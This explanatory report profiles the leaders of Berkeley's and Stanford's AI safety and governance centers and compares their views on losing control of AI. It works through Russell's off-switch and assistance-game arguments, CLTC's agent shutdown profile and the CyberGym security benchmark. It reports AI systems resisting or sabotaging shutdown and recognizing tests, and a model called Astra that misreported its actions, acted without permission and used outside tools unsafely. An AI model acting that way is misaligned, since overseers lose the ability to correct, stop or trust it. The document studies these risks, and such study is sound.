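# The directors of Berkeley's and Stanford's AI safety and governance centers, and their views of AI risk

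## Who leads each center, and since when

The University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University have eight centers between them that study the safety or governance of artificial intelligence (AI), or that shape the public debate about it. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues something nobody wanted. AI governance means deciding which laws, standards and institutions should apply to AI. Berkeley has the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) Lab, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) and the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI). Stanford has the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), the Center for AI Safety and the Existential Risks Initiative.

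Most of the centers' directors are computer scientists, and a few are famous outside the field. Stuart Russell of CHAI co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Fei-Fei Li, HAI's founding director, built ImageNet, a database of millions of labeled images. In *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*, Gioino (2026) credits ImageNet with helping to start the 2012 boom in deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. Russell and Li both advise governments, but they disagree about how dangerous AI could become.

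Of the eight bodies, CHAI is part of BAIR, a much larger laboratory, and CRFM is one of several centers that HAI runs. Russell therefore leads CHAI and is a member of BAIR, and Percy Liang leads CRFM and is a member of HAI.

A professor who directs one of these centers sets its research agenda, raises its money, has a large say in hiring and speaks for it in public. Many centers also have an executive director, usually not a professor, who runs the organization day to day. Russell (2023) explained in *Progress Report* that CHAI relies on gifts from independent donors. In the year to May 2023, CHAI added three postdoctoral researchers, four affiliated faculty and two graduate students. In the same year, Russell gave hundreds of talks and interviews and met officials or legislators' staff in places including Britain, France, Singapore and the United States.

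A director has no such power over colleagues' research or opinions. Professors choose their own research questions, and people move between centers whose directors disagree. For example, CHAI's *People* lists the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh among its alumni, and she is now a senior fellow at HAI. Russell speaks as CHAI's director when he warns about AI, but others at CHAI don't have to agree with him.

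| Body | Founded | What it is for | Present head | Earlier heads | Post confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley | 2016 | Turning AI research toward systems that are provably beneficial to people | Stuart Russell, faculty director; Mark Nitzberg, executive director | None; Russell is the founder | July 2026 |
| BAIR, Berkeley | By 2016 | Basic research in computer vision, machine learning, language, planning and robotics | Trevor Darrell and Pieter Abbeel, co-directors | None known | Darrell 2025; Abbeel September 2026 |
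| CLTC, Berkeley | 2015 | Research on the future security of digital technology, including AI | Ann Cleaveland, executive director | Betsy Cooper, executive director | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| RDI, Berkeley | Uncertain | Research on decentralized systems, such as blockchains, and on responsible AI | Dawn Song and Christine Parlour, co-directors | None known | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| HAI, Stanford | 2019 | Research, teaching and policy work on AI that augments people | James Landay, director; Russell Wald, executive director | Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, co-directors; Landay, co-director | November 2026 |
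| CRFM, Stanford | 2021 | The study of foundation models | Percy Liang | None known | November 2026, as leader since the launch |
| Center for AI Safety, Stanford | Uncertain | Methods for making AI systems safe and trustworthy | Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer | None known | Not confirmed for 2026 |
| Existential Risks Initiative, Stanford | Uncertain | Research and teaching on existential risks | Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards | None known | Not confirmed for 2026; may be inactive |

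### Berkeley

Stuart Russell has been CHAI's only director in its ten years. He still held the post in July 2026 and also directed Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, according to *Stuart Russell*, a profile from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In 2022, CHAI had its headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell (CHAI, 2022). The only other professor listed under "Faculty" on its staff list is Satinder Singh Baveja, who works at Michigan.

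CHAI's stated objective is to reorient AI research as a whole "towards provably beneficial systems". Russell wants systems that can be proven to work across a wide range of situations, including ones nobody expected. He argued in 2023 that current deep learning falls well short of this because its builders do not know what principles a trained network operates on. His own proposal is the assistance game, a model in which a machine must serve a person's preferences without knowing at the outset what they are. CHAI's researchers also study the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media, how an adversary can make a trained network fail, and cooperation among several agents, human or artificial.

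CHAI is a prominent but fairly small academic group. Its student researchers published 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023, and four of its students finished doctorates. They went on to DeepMind, BAIR, Carnegie Mellon University and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, six years after it opened, and 51 people attended.

Mark Nitzberg is CHAI's executive director. He previously worked at Bell Laboratories, Microsoft and Amazon and built companies that applied AI to health care, finance and education. By July 2026 he was also interim executive director of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, according to his profile on FAR.AI's website.

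BAIR is a general AI laboratory, and safety is a small part of what its members do. According to Robohub's *BAIR Blog*, it has over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students, and "human-compatible AI" is one of several themes that cut across the lab. Trevor Darrell, a computer vision specialist, founded the lab and was still one of its leaders in 2025, according to Embedded Vision Summit's *Trevor Darrell*, a speaker's biography for an industry conference. He also co-leads Berkeley DeepDrive, a consortium with industry. The other co-director is Pieter Abbeel, who has reportedly held the post since 2016 and also runs the Berkeley Robot Learning Lab. *Pieter Abbeel*, from the University of California technology institute CITRIS, still gave both titles in September 2026. BAIR has so many professors in so many fields that its leaders can hardly commit the lab to a view of AI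 risk in the way that Russell can commit CHAI.

CLTC and RDI both started with subjects other than AI. CLTC began in 2015 as a computer security research center. Betsy Cooper was its executive director before Ann Cleaveland. Most of its AI work is in a separate program, the AI Security Initiative. Jessica Newman directed that program, and Nada Madkour appears to have succeeded her by August 2026. RDI grew out of work on blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls. Its co-directors' fields reflect that origin, since Dawn Song is a computer security researcher and Christine Parlour is a professor of finance. The posts at both centers could have changed during 2026.

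### Stanford

HAI opened in March 2019. Li founded it with the philosopher John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost (chief academic officer), and the computer scientists Christopher Manning and James Landay. Li and Etchemendy co-directed it. They set it up to pursue human-centered AI, which means building AI that augments people rather than replacing them, and designing it with users, communities and society in mind.

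Landay joined them in leading the institute some years later. His field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines and how to design machines that suit them. He earned his first degree at Berkeley in 1990 and later taught there. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Leadership* listed three co-directors: Li, who was on leave from her professorship; Etchemendy; and Landay, who was acting co-director. Li had co-founded a company, World Labs, in 2024. Landay may have been covering for her, although HAI did not give that as the reason.

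Landay became sole director in early 2026, very probably between January 23 and April 2. The best evidence is the list of press appearances in Stanford HAI's *James Landay*, where the captions give his title as "Co-Director" on January 23 and "Director" on April 2. The captions don't show when he went from acting to full co-director, because they leave out "acting" even in 2024, when he presumably still held the acting role.

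On May 4, 2026, Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, an initiative dating from 2018 that ran research centers in subjects from astrophysics to sustainability. The merged institute kept HAI's name. Two HAI articles from that day describe Landay's position differently. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026) describes him as "continuing" as Denning Director (the title carries a donor's name), while Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026) calls him the "newly appointed director of the new" institute. Both can be true, because he had already been sole director of the old HAI for at least a month and became the first director of the combined institute that day.

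Etchemendy's departure as co-director is harder to date. He held the post in February 2025 but no longer held it by the day of the merger, since he was continuing as a senior fellow and advisor, according to the announcement. He most likely gave it up by April 2, 2026, because Landay could not have been sole director while Etchemendy was still co-director. In late November, Etchemendy was still a senior fellow, according to Stanford HAI's *People of HAI*.

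Li no longer runs HAI, but she kept the title of founding director and took on two new roles. She is Special Advisor on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, covering research, partnerships, education and student careers in all seven of the university's schools. She also co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford. Hennessy said the council's job is to give an outside perspective and help "identify and secure the resources" that HAI needs.

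Stanford Data Science lost its separate head in the merger. Emmanuel Candès, a mathematician and statistician, launched and led it before the economist Guido Imbens took over in 2025. Imbens led the transition team with Landay and Li, then returned to teaching and research early in 2026. Candès is now an associate director of HAI, responsible for computing. Stanford Data Science's most tangible contribution to the merger was Marlowe, a high-performance computing cluster. HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars, a corporate affiliates program and a record of $60 million in research grants.

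Landay's plans for the merged institute give a fair idea of what a director can decide. He wants to support teams of 20 to 30 people, including engineers, data scientists and designers as well as professors and students, where a traditional academic laboratory might have five. He has organized the work around scientific discovery, education and the effects of AI on society. He has also made it a condition of all this work that code, data, models and courses should be public. He ties this to safety, arguing that nobody can tell whether an AI system is "safe or harmful" without knowing what is in it. The aims are broad enough to include almost any Stanford professor who works with AI, which suits an institute that Levin calls "the front door for AI at Stanford". This breadth also makes HAI very different from CHAI, which was founded to work on one research problem.

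Russell Wald was executive director of Stanford HAI by February 2025 and still held the post in November 2026. He had earlier set up the institute's policy and society work and served as its managing director for that area, before becoming deputy director. Policy is a substantial part of what HAI does. It runs a Congressional Boot Camp that teaches lawmakers and their staff about AI, and it publishes the AI Index, an annual collection of data on AI's progress and impact.

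Percy Liang has led CRFM since 2021, when the center opened alongside the report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The term was coined at Stanford that year. As of November 26, 2026, Stanford HAI's *About* page names Liang as the center's leader at its launch and mentions no successor.

The leadership of Stanford's other two bodies is less certain. Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer are associated with the Center for AI Safety, which works on methods for making AI systems dependable. In November 2026 Kochenderfer was director of the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory and an associate director of HAI, but HAI's entry for him does not mention the safety center. The Existential Risks Initiative is concerned with risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future,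 including those from AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, and Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, have led it, and it may no longer be active.

### Company posts

Li holds the most senior company job of any of these leaders. She was chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud before returning to Stanford in 2018. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, which builds "world models", AI systems that learn from video and similar data how objects move in three-dimensional space so that robots, for instance, can find their way around. The company raised about $1 billion. On September 28, 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in stock (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had been an early investor in World Labs.

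AMD completed the purchase on November 16, and Li became its executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting to Su. Ten days later, HAI still listed her as founding director, senior fellow, co-chair of the advisory council, adviser to the president and Sequoia Professor of Computer Science. These titles don't show how she divides her time, and the listing no longer includes the 2025 note that she was on leave as a professor. Li now advises Stanford's president on AI, including the university's partnerships, while she is an executive at a company that sells chips for training and running AI.

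Other leaders have company ties too. Liang co-founded Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI models, and Song founded Oasis Labs, a blockchain company. Abbeel joined Amazon in 2024, when it hired the founders of his robotics company, Covariant. The three leaders' current roles at those companies are uncertain. Landay's ties are older. He directed an Intel research laboratory in Seattle from 2003 to 2006, and NetRaker, a company he co-founded, was sold in 2004.

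## How the leaders differ on losing control of AI

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Russell thinks this could happen and could end in human extinction. Li regards AI as a tool and objects to talk of extinction. Landay and Etchemendy, her colleagues at HAI, have focused on how AI affects the people who use it and live with it. BAIR's two directors have put their names to warnings much closer to Russell's view.

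### Russell's argument

Most AI follows what Russell calls the "standard model", in which people choose an objective, such as winning a chess game or getting to the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. This worked well in laboratories, he said in an October 2026 interview summarized in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), because a robot that can only roll around a room can't do much that its designers haven't foreseen. Problems arise when a machine has many more options and acts in the real world.

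Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too, because his wish left out things he cared about. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) gives another example. If designers reward a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again, and a cleverer robot would only do this faster.

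A person could switch off the vacuum cleaner. Russell's second step is that a capable enough machine would have a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve any objective while it is off. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine could reach this conclusion without a fear of death or a survival instinct, just by working out what would stop it from achieving its objective.

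This account applies less well to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they begin by learning to imitate human writing. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell argued that imitation creates a similar danger. He reasoned that people write to achieve goals, so a system that imitates them well will probably acquire human goals and pursue them for itself. His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. This argument is weaker than the one about the off switch, because a chatbot can produce a marriage proposal by copying love stories, without having any lasting goal.

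Russell has become blunter about the politics of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he accused governments of letting companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) reported that in June he said humanity was losing control of AI. He also sees a risk even from AI that obeys people. He told CNN (2023) that people might come to depend on AI so heavily that they lose the incentive to learn anything.

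### The assistance game and the off switch

Russell's remedy is to build machines without a fixed objective of their own. In an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, which the person's preferences determine. The person knows these preferences, but the robot starts with only a range of possibilities and a probability for each, which it updates as it watches the person act. It doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee without starting to want it itself.

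Both players gain when the robot understands the person better, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game about office supplies. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Making two staples is worth 1.02 to the person, and making one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong liking for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person does better by giving up 0.02 at first to show their preferences more clearly. A robot that assumes people always act as if nobody were watching would misread that choice.

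*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth -10.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
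|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Waits for a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is better than acting by 4, the expected loss that the person prevents (0.4 × 10). The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone without being programmed to obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

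The result depends on the person's decision being evidence about the action. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two choices.

### Objections to the off-switch result

People make mistakes, so suppose the person blocks a good action, or allows a bad one, with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 - *e*) - 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 - 10*e*. If *e* is above 0.4, this is less than 2, the value of acting alone, so the robot does better not to wait. In this example the robot waits only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong itself. A robot that is 99% sure of its action will wait only for a person who errs less than 1% of the time.

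Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Their model of human error assumes that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, which is more favorable to people than a flat error rate. But the same problem remains for a very confident machine, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) came to a similar conclusion. Making every machine extremely uncertain wouldn't solve the problem either, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants will keep asking and get nothing done.

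In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), Russell and three Berkeley colleagues proved that when people are imperfect, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that follows every order. For example, a self-driving car should hand control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual driving by accident. However, this assumes that the robot's model of the person is right, and they think it almost certainly won't be. In their analysis, a robot was less obedient than it should have been if its model left out something the person cared about, and more obedient if its model included irrelevant things. They recommended giving robots richer models than seem necessary and erring on the side of obedience for now.

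In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) thought this was too optimistic. In his example, a robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or -50, depending on what the person wants. A programmer gets a sign wrong, so the robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. The risky option then looks better than the safe one whatever the robot learns about the person's preferences, so it ignores an order to shut down. If there is a 10% chance of the bug, and half of those cases are disastrous, the expected loss is 2.5, which is more than the robot could ever gain by working properly.

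A hard-wired off switch solves the problem in this example, but only until the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which the switch works. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on one small piece of verified code, so that it would work even if the machine was wrong about some human preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) pursues a related idea and ranks safety, including obedience to shutdown, above the machine's task. Carey's objection seems to me the most damaging one to Russell's proposal, because people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong.

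CHAI has found another limit. The 2016 proof assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops that assumption. In one example, a person wants to delete files with an assistant's help. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. Code for the old version fails harmlessly on the new one, but code for the new version crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average payoff is 1.75. The assistant that gets the highest payoff therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. Giving the person more information can even make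 the assistant ask less often.

In the file example, the person benefits on average when the assistant bypasses them. Bypassing them becomes dangerous when the assistant is wrong about what it knows, which is Carey's problem.

A more philosophical objection is that people may not have a consistent set of preferences for a machine to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that some values can't be measured on one scale, so the "true" reward function doesn't exist. In an assistance game, the robot is uncertain which reward function a person has, but the game assumes that there is one. The 2016 papers do make this assumption, and more learning wouldn't correct it.

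### From small games to language models

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, studied a much larger game in *AssistanceZero*. In it, an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans. A standard learning algorithm built almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses about where to put a block were wrong. AssistanceZero learns to predict the plan and the player's next moves, and uses those predictions to choose its own moves.

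In simulations, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections, removing similar misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two.

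Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to train a language model in the same way, but left this for future work. The messages in a chat would be the moves, the user's task would be the hidden goal, and another model would judge whether the task got done. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to existing language models without retraining them. Its system lists guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the likely improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they reasoned more.

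When users could easily correct a mistake, the system often acted first and asked later. This makes sense for a question about trivia, but not for an action that nobody can undo. Both studies measured how helpful an assistant was, and neither gave it an off switch that it could disable. Other recent work is mostly theoretical, such as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), or takes a different approach. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains models to complete the obvious parts of a task and leave the user in a better position to do the rest, without trying to learn the user's preferences.

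In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model with some of the faults Russell worries about. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Pearl considered these blunders and saw no sign of the model going "rogue". Assistance games are meant to prevent AI from acting without permission, but doing so falls far short of resisting shutdown.

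In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell said of OpenAI's decision, "I think it's about time." He added that alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want, can't be perfect, and that he regrets using the term, which he dates to 2014. He objects that people now take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want and can then be left to run. He would rather have governments certify AI models before release, as they do airliners.

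These remarks fit the assistance game, in which the machine never needs to be certain about human preferences. But they are more modest than the hope in the 2016 paper for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose".

### Li, Landay and Etchemendy

Li regards AI as a tool that has the values of the people who make it. She dislikes talk of AI "replacing" people, and told the Guardian in 2023 that she was more concerned about existing risks than about extinction.

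In a 2024 essay for Time, Etchemendy and Li argued that language models aren't sentient because they have no bodies, and so none of the physical states that produce hunger or pain. When a model writes "I'm hungry," they argued, it is only producing a likely sentence. They may well be right, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on sentience, since the robot in it prevents people from switching it off without feeling anything.

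Landay's approach follows HAI's program of designing for communities and society as well as users. When software advises judges on bail, for example, the judge is the user, but defendants and their families have more to lose, and if every court buys the software, its errors affect the whole justice system.

Li's views on military AI have changed, at least in emphasis, from what she would refuse to do herself to what she expects armies to do. In 2018, when she worked at Google, the company had a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, to analyze drone footage. She supported the deal in internal emails but urged colleagues not to mention AI when announcing it, and she told the New York Times that working to weaponize AI was against her principles. In November 2026 she described a "messy reality" and told the writer Walter Isaacson that it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to imagine that armies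 wouldn't use AI, as Gioino reported. She wouldn't take a side on whether technology companies should work with the military. Her statements don't contradict each other, since a person can expect armies to use AI and still refuse to build weapons.

Li's view of AI as a tool doesn't answer Russell's concern. Russell agrees that a machine's objective comes from people, just as Midas chose his own wish. He worries that people will give a machine an objective that differs from what they want, and that it will be capable enough to stop them from correcting the mistake. To answer him, Li would need a reason to think that people will always be able to stop such a machine, and calling it a tool doesn't provide one. A hammer does nothing until somebody picks it up, whereas Astra sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,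 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also cites tests in which language models resisted shutdown.

Li and Landay are mostly concerned with harms that Russell's model, the off-switch game, leaves out. The game has one person and one robot, and the robot succeeds if it serves that person. An autonomous weapon that did exactly what its owner wanted, and always let its owner switch it off, would meet that standard and still kill people. The same is true of software that helps an employer spy on staff. Preventing these harms and keeping a capable machine under control are separate problems, and solving one wouldn't solve the other.

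### BAIR's directors and the Existential Risks Initiative

Abbeel, one of BAIR's directors, co-wrote both of the 2016 papers and so helped create the theory behind Russell's proposal. He, Darrell and Russell also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, with Bengio, Hinton and others. The paper warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, with human extinction as a possible result. It urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Darrell and Abbeel were both willing to call such a disaster a serious possibility, though a paper with 25 authors doesn't show how likely either of them thinks it is.

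Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative put most of its effort into teaching and training. Luby and Edwards taught first-year students a course on preventing human extinction, which included AI among its topics. The initiative also ran summer fellowships in which students researched an existential risk with a mentor.

The initiative's most lasting product is probably MATS, a program that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced ones. MATS began in 2021 with a small group studying the theory of alignment and later became an independent organization in Berkeley.

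## How the centers test, measure and verify AI systems

Russell wants governments to certify AI models before release. To do that, they would need a way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and nobody has a method that covers every kind of harm. The other centers have worked on parts of the problem. RDI tests what AI can do to insecure software, and CLTC writes guidance for organizations that use AI agents. CRFM and HAI collect public information about models, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety tries to prove that systems meet their requirements.

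### Security testing at RDI

Song thinks people should judge an AI system by how it behaves when someone is trying to make it fail. She has argued in talks that attackers follow every new technology, and that they will have more reason to attack AI as it controls more systems. In 2018, Song and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image-recognition system classified it as a speed limit sign. An average error rate misses this danger because the stickers an attacker would place on purpose would hardly ever land there by chance.

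AI can also carry out attacks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Song's group, tested how well AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can reproduce known security flaws. Its benchmark, or standard test, contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source software projects. In the main task, an agent gets a description of a flaw and the code from before developers fixed the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. Human experts take about five hours to do this from a public report.

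The researchers score the agent objectively by running its input on the old version of the program and on the repaired one, with added checks that crash the program if it misuses memory. The agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the repaired one doesn't, because this shows that the input triggered the right flaw. The agent's score is the percentage of flaws it reproduces.

In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 22.0%, with extended reasoning turned on. Without extended reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 17.9%, and GPT-5 scored 7.7%. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached 83.1%, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Anthropic ran that test itself on all 1,507 flaws, whereas GPT-5's 22.0% came from a sample of 300, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in samples could hardly explain a gap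 of 61 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber later scored 85.6%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, and AI Era's *CyberGym Benchmark* (2026) gives 88.45% for Microsoft's MDASH system.

CyberGym's main task is now too easy to separate the best systems. The security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the difference between 90% and 95% may only show who has tuned a system to the benchmark. Song's group has already built a harder test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), in which agents must handle everything from discovering a flaw to repairing it, using 920 flaws from 139 projects.

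CyberGym covers memory errors in programs written mainly in C and C++, so it can't show how well an agent would steal a password or exploit a badly configured server. It also can't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more. During the research, agents found 34 previously unknown flaws. The researchers reported them to the projects' maintainers, but a criminal with the same agents would have kept them secret. Song is concerned about AI both as an attacker and as a target, and CyberGym tests only the first.

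Song focuses on attackers, but she also takes Russell's fears seriously. In 2024, she and her co-authors warned in Science about losing control of autonomous AI. Even a perfectly obedient system would worry her, because it might follow a criminal's instructions.

Song connects decentralization to safety by asking whom people have to trust. If one company holds everybody's data, a thief has to break into only one place, and the company can misuse the data itself. She has worked on hardware that lets a program use data without showing it to the computer's operator, and on blockchains that can record who allowed which use. Decentralization could reduce the danger from powerful companies, but it could also increase the danger of losing control of AI, because an agent running on many machines with no single owner would be harder to switch off.

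### Risk management at CLTC

CLTC's method applies to organizations as much as to models. It starts from a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published in January 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists the framework's four functions as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Roughly, an organization decides who is responsible, identifies its risks, tests for them and acts on the results.

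In February 2026, Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues at CLTC extended the framework to AI agents in the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*. They kept the four functions but argued that checking a model by itself isn't enough when it can set its own intermediate goals, use tools and pass work to other agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), they define six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where the user only watches. They say an organization that runs agents at the top two levels should have an emergency shutdown and keep full records of what the agents do.

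Resistance to shutdown, the problem in Russell's off-switch game, shows how the profile works:

- **Govern:** The organization writes a shutdown policy and decides who can use it.
- **Map:** It considers whether its agent could interfere with being stopped. Madkour and colleagues cite tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.
- **Measure:** Specialists try to provoke the behavior under realistic conditions, including with several agents working together. This is difficult because some models can recognize a test.
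- **Manage:** The organization sets triggers that stop the agent automatically, for instance if it opens data it has no permission to use. It keeps a manual switch as a last resort, adds safeguards against circumvention, and investigates before restarting the agent.

The organization ends up with a list of risks, test results and a plan for each risk, but these don't prove that the plans would work. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) points out that an agent may have handed tasks and access keys to other agents before anyone shuts it down, and that shutting it down won't stop them. It also objects that human checks would come too late, after the agent has made the important decisions. That objection goes too far, because according to PPC Land, Madkour and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's plans before it carries them out. But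 the first objection is a serious problem for any organization that relies on one switch.

So far, the public evidence that the profile is being used comes from researchers. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for 16 indicators, most of them based on the profile's high-priority recommendations. They found good coverage of agents' identities and permissions, testing before release, and security products, but weaker coverage of emergency shutdown, incident reporting and compensation for harm. They suggest that companies disclose less where a commitment might cost them money. However, public documents may leave out controls that a company uses or describe ones that it doesn't.

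This shows that the profile is useful for assessing a company, but not that Microsoft or any other company follows it. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda that mainly lists work that still needs doing, also cites the profile. In a survey that HAI published, a third of organizations said NIST's framework had influenced them, but the question was about the original framework.

CLTC assumes that the same model can be safe in one organization and dangerous in another. Its list of harms ranges from discrimination and leaks of private data to loss of control. Madkour and colleagues admit that methods for measuring some of these harms, especially deception by an AI system, are still immature.

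### Measurement and openness at CRFM and HAI

Liang's main concern is that many products depend on a few foundation models, whose makers disclose little about them. He and his colleagues warned in 2021 that a defect in one model could spread to everything built on it. His first major response was HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which his group launched in 2022. At the time, developers often chose their own tests, so outsiders couldn't compare models properly. HELM tested 30 models on the same tasks and scored them on accuracy, bias, toxicity and other qualities. It couldn't show how a model would respond to kinds of questions its designers hadn't thought to include.

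The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

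| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports, with some new disclosures |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Companies' reports, or the researchers' searches |

Transparency rose and fell less clearly than the averages suggest. In 2024, companies earned many of their extra points by giving the researchers information that hadn't been public before. In 2025, the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But part of the decline was real, because some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed earlier. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

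*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on what they disclose, so a high score doesn't mean a model is safe. A company that reports high carbon emissions gets the same point as one that reports low emissions. The index is better at showing where outsiders lack information. In the first edition (2023), companies earned on average 62% of the points for describing what their models could do and only 24% for disclosing risks.

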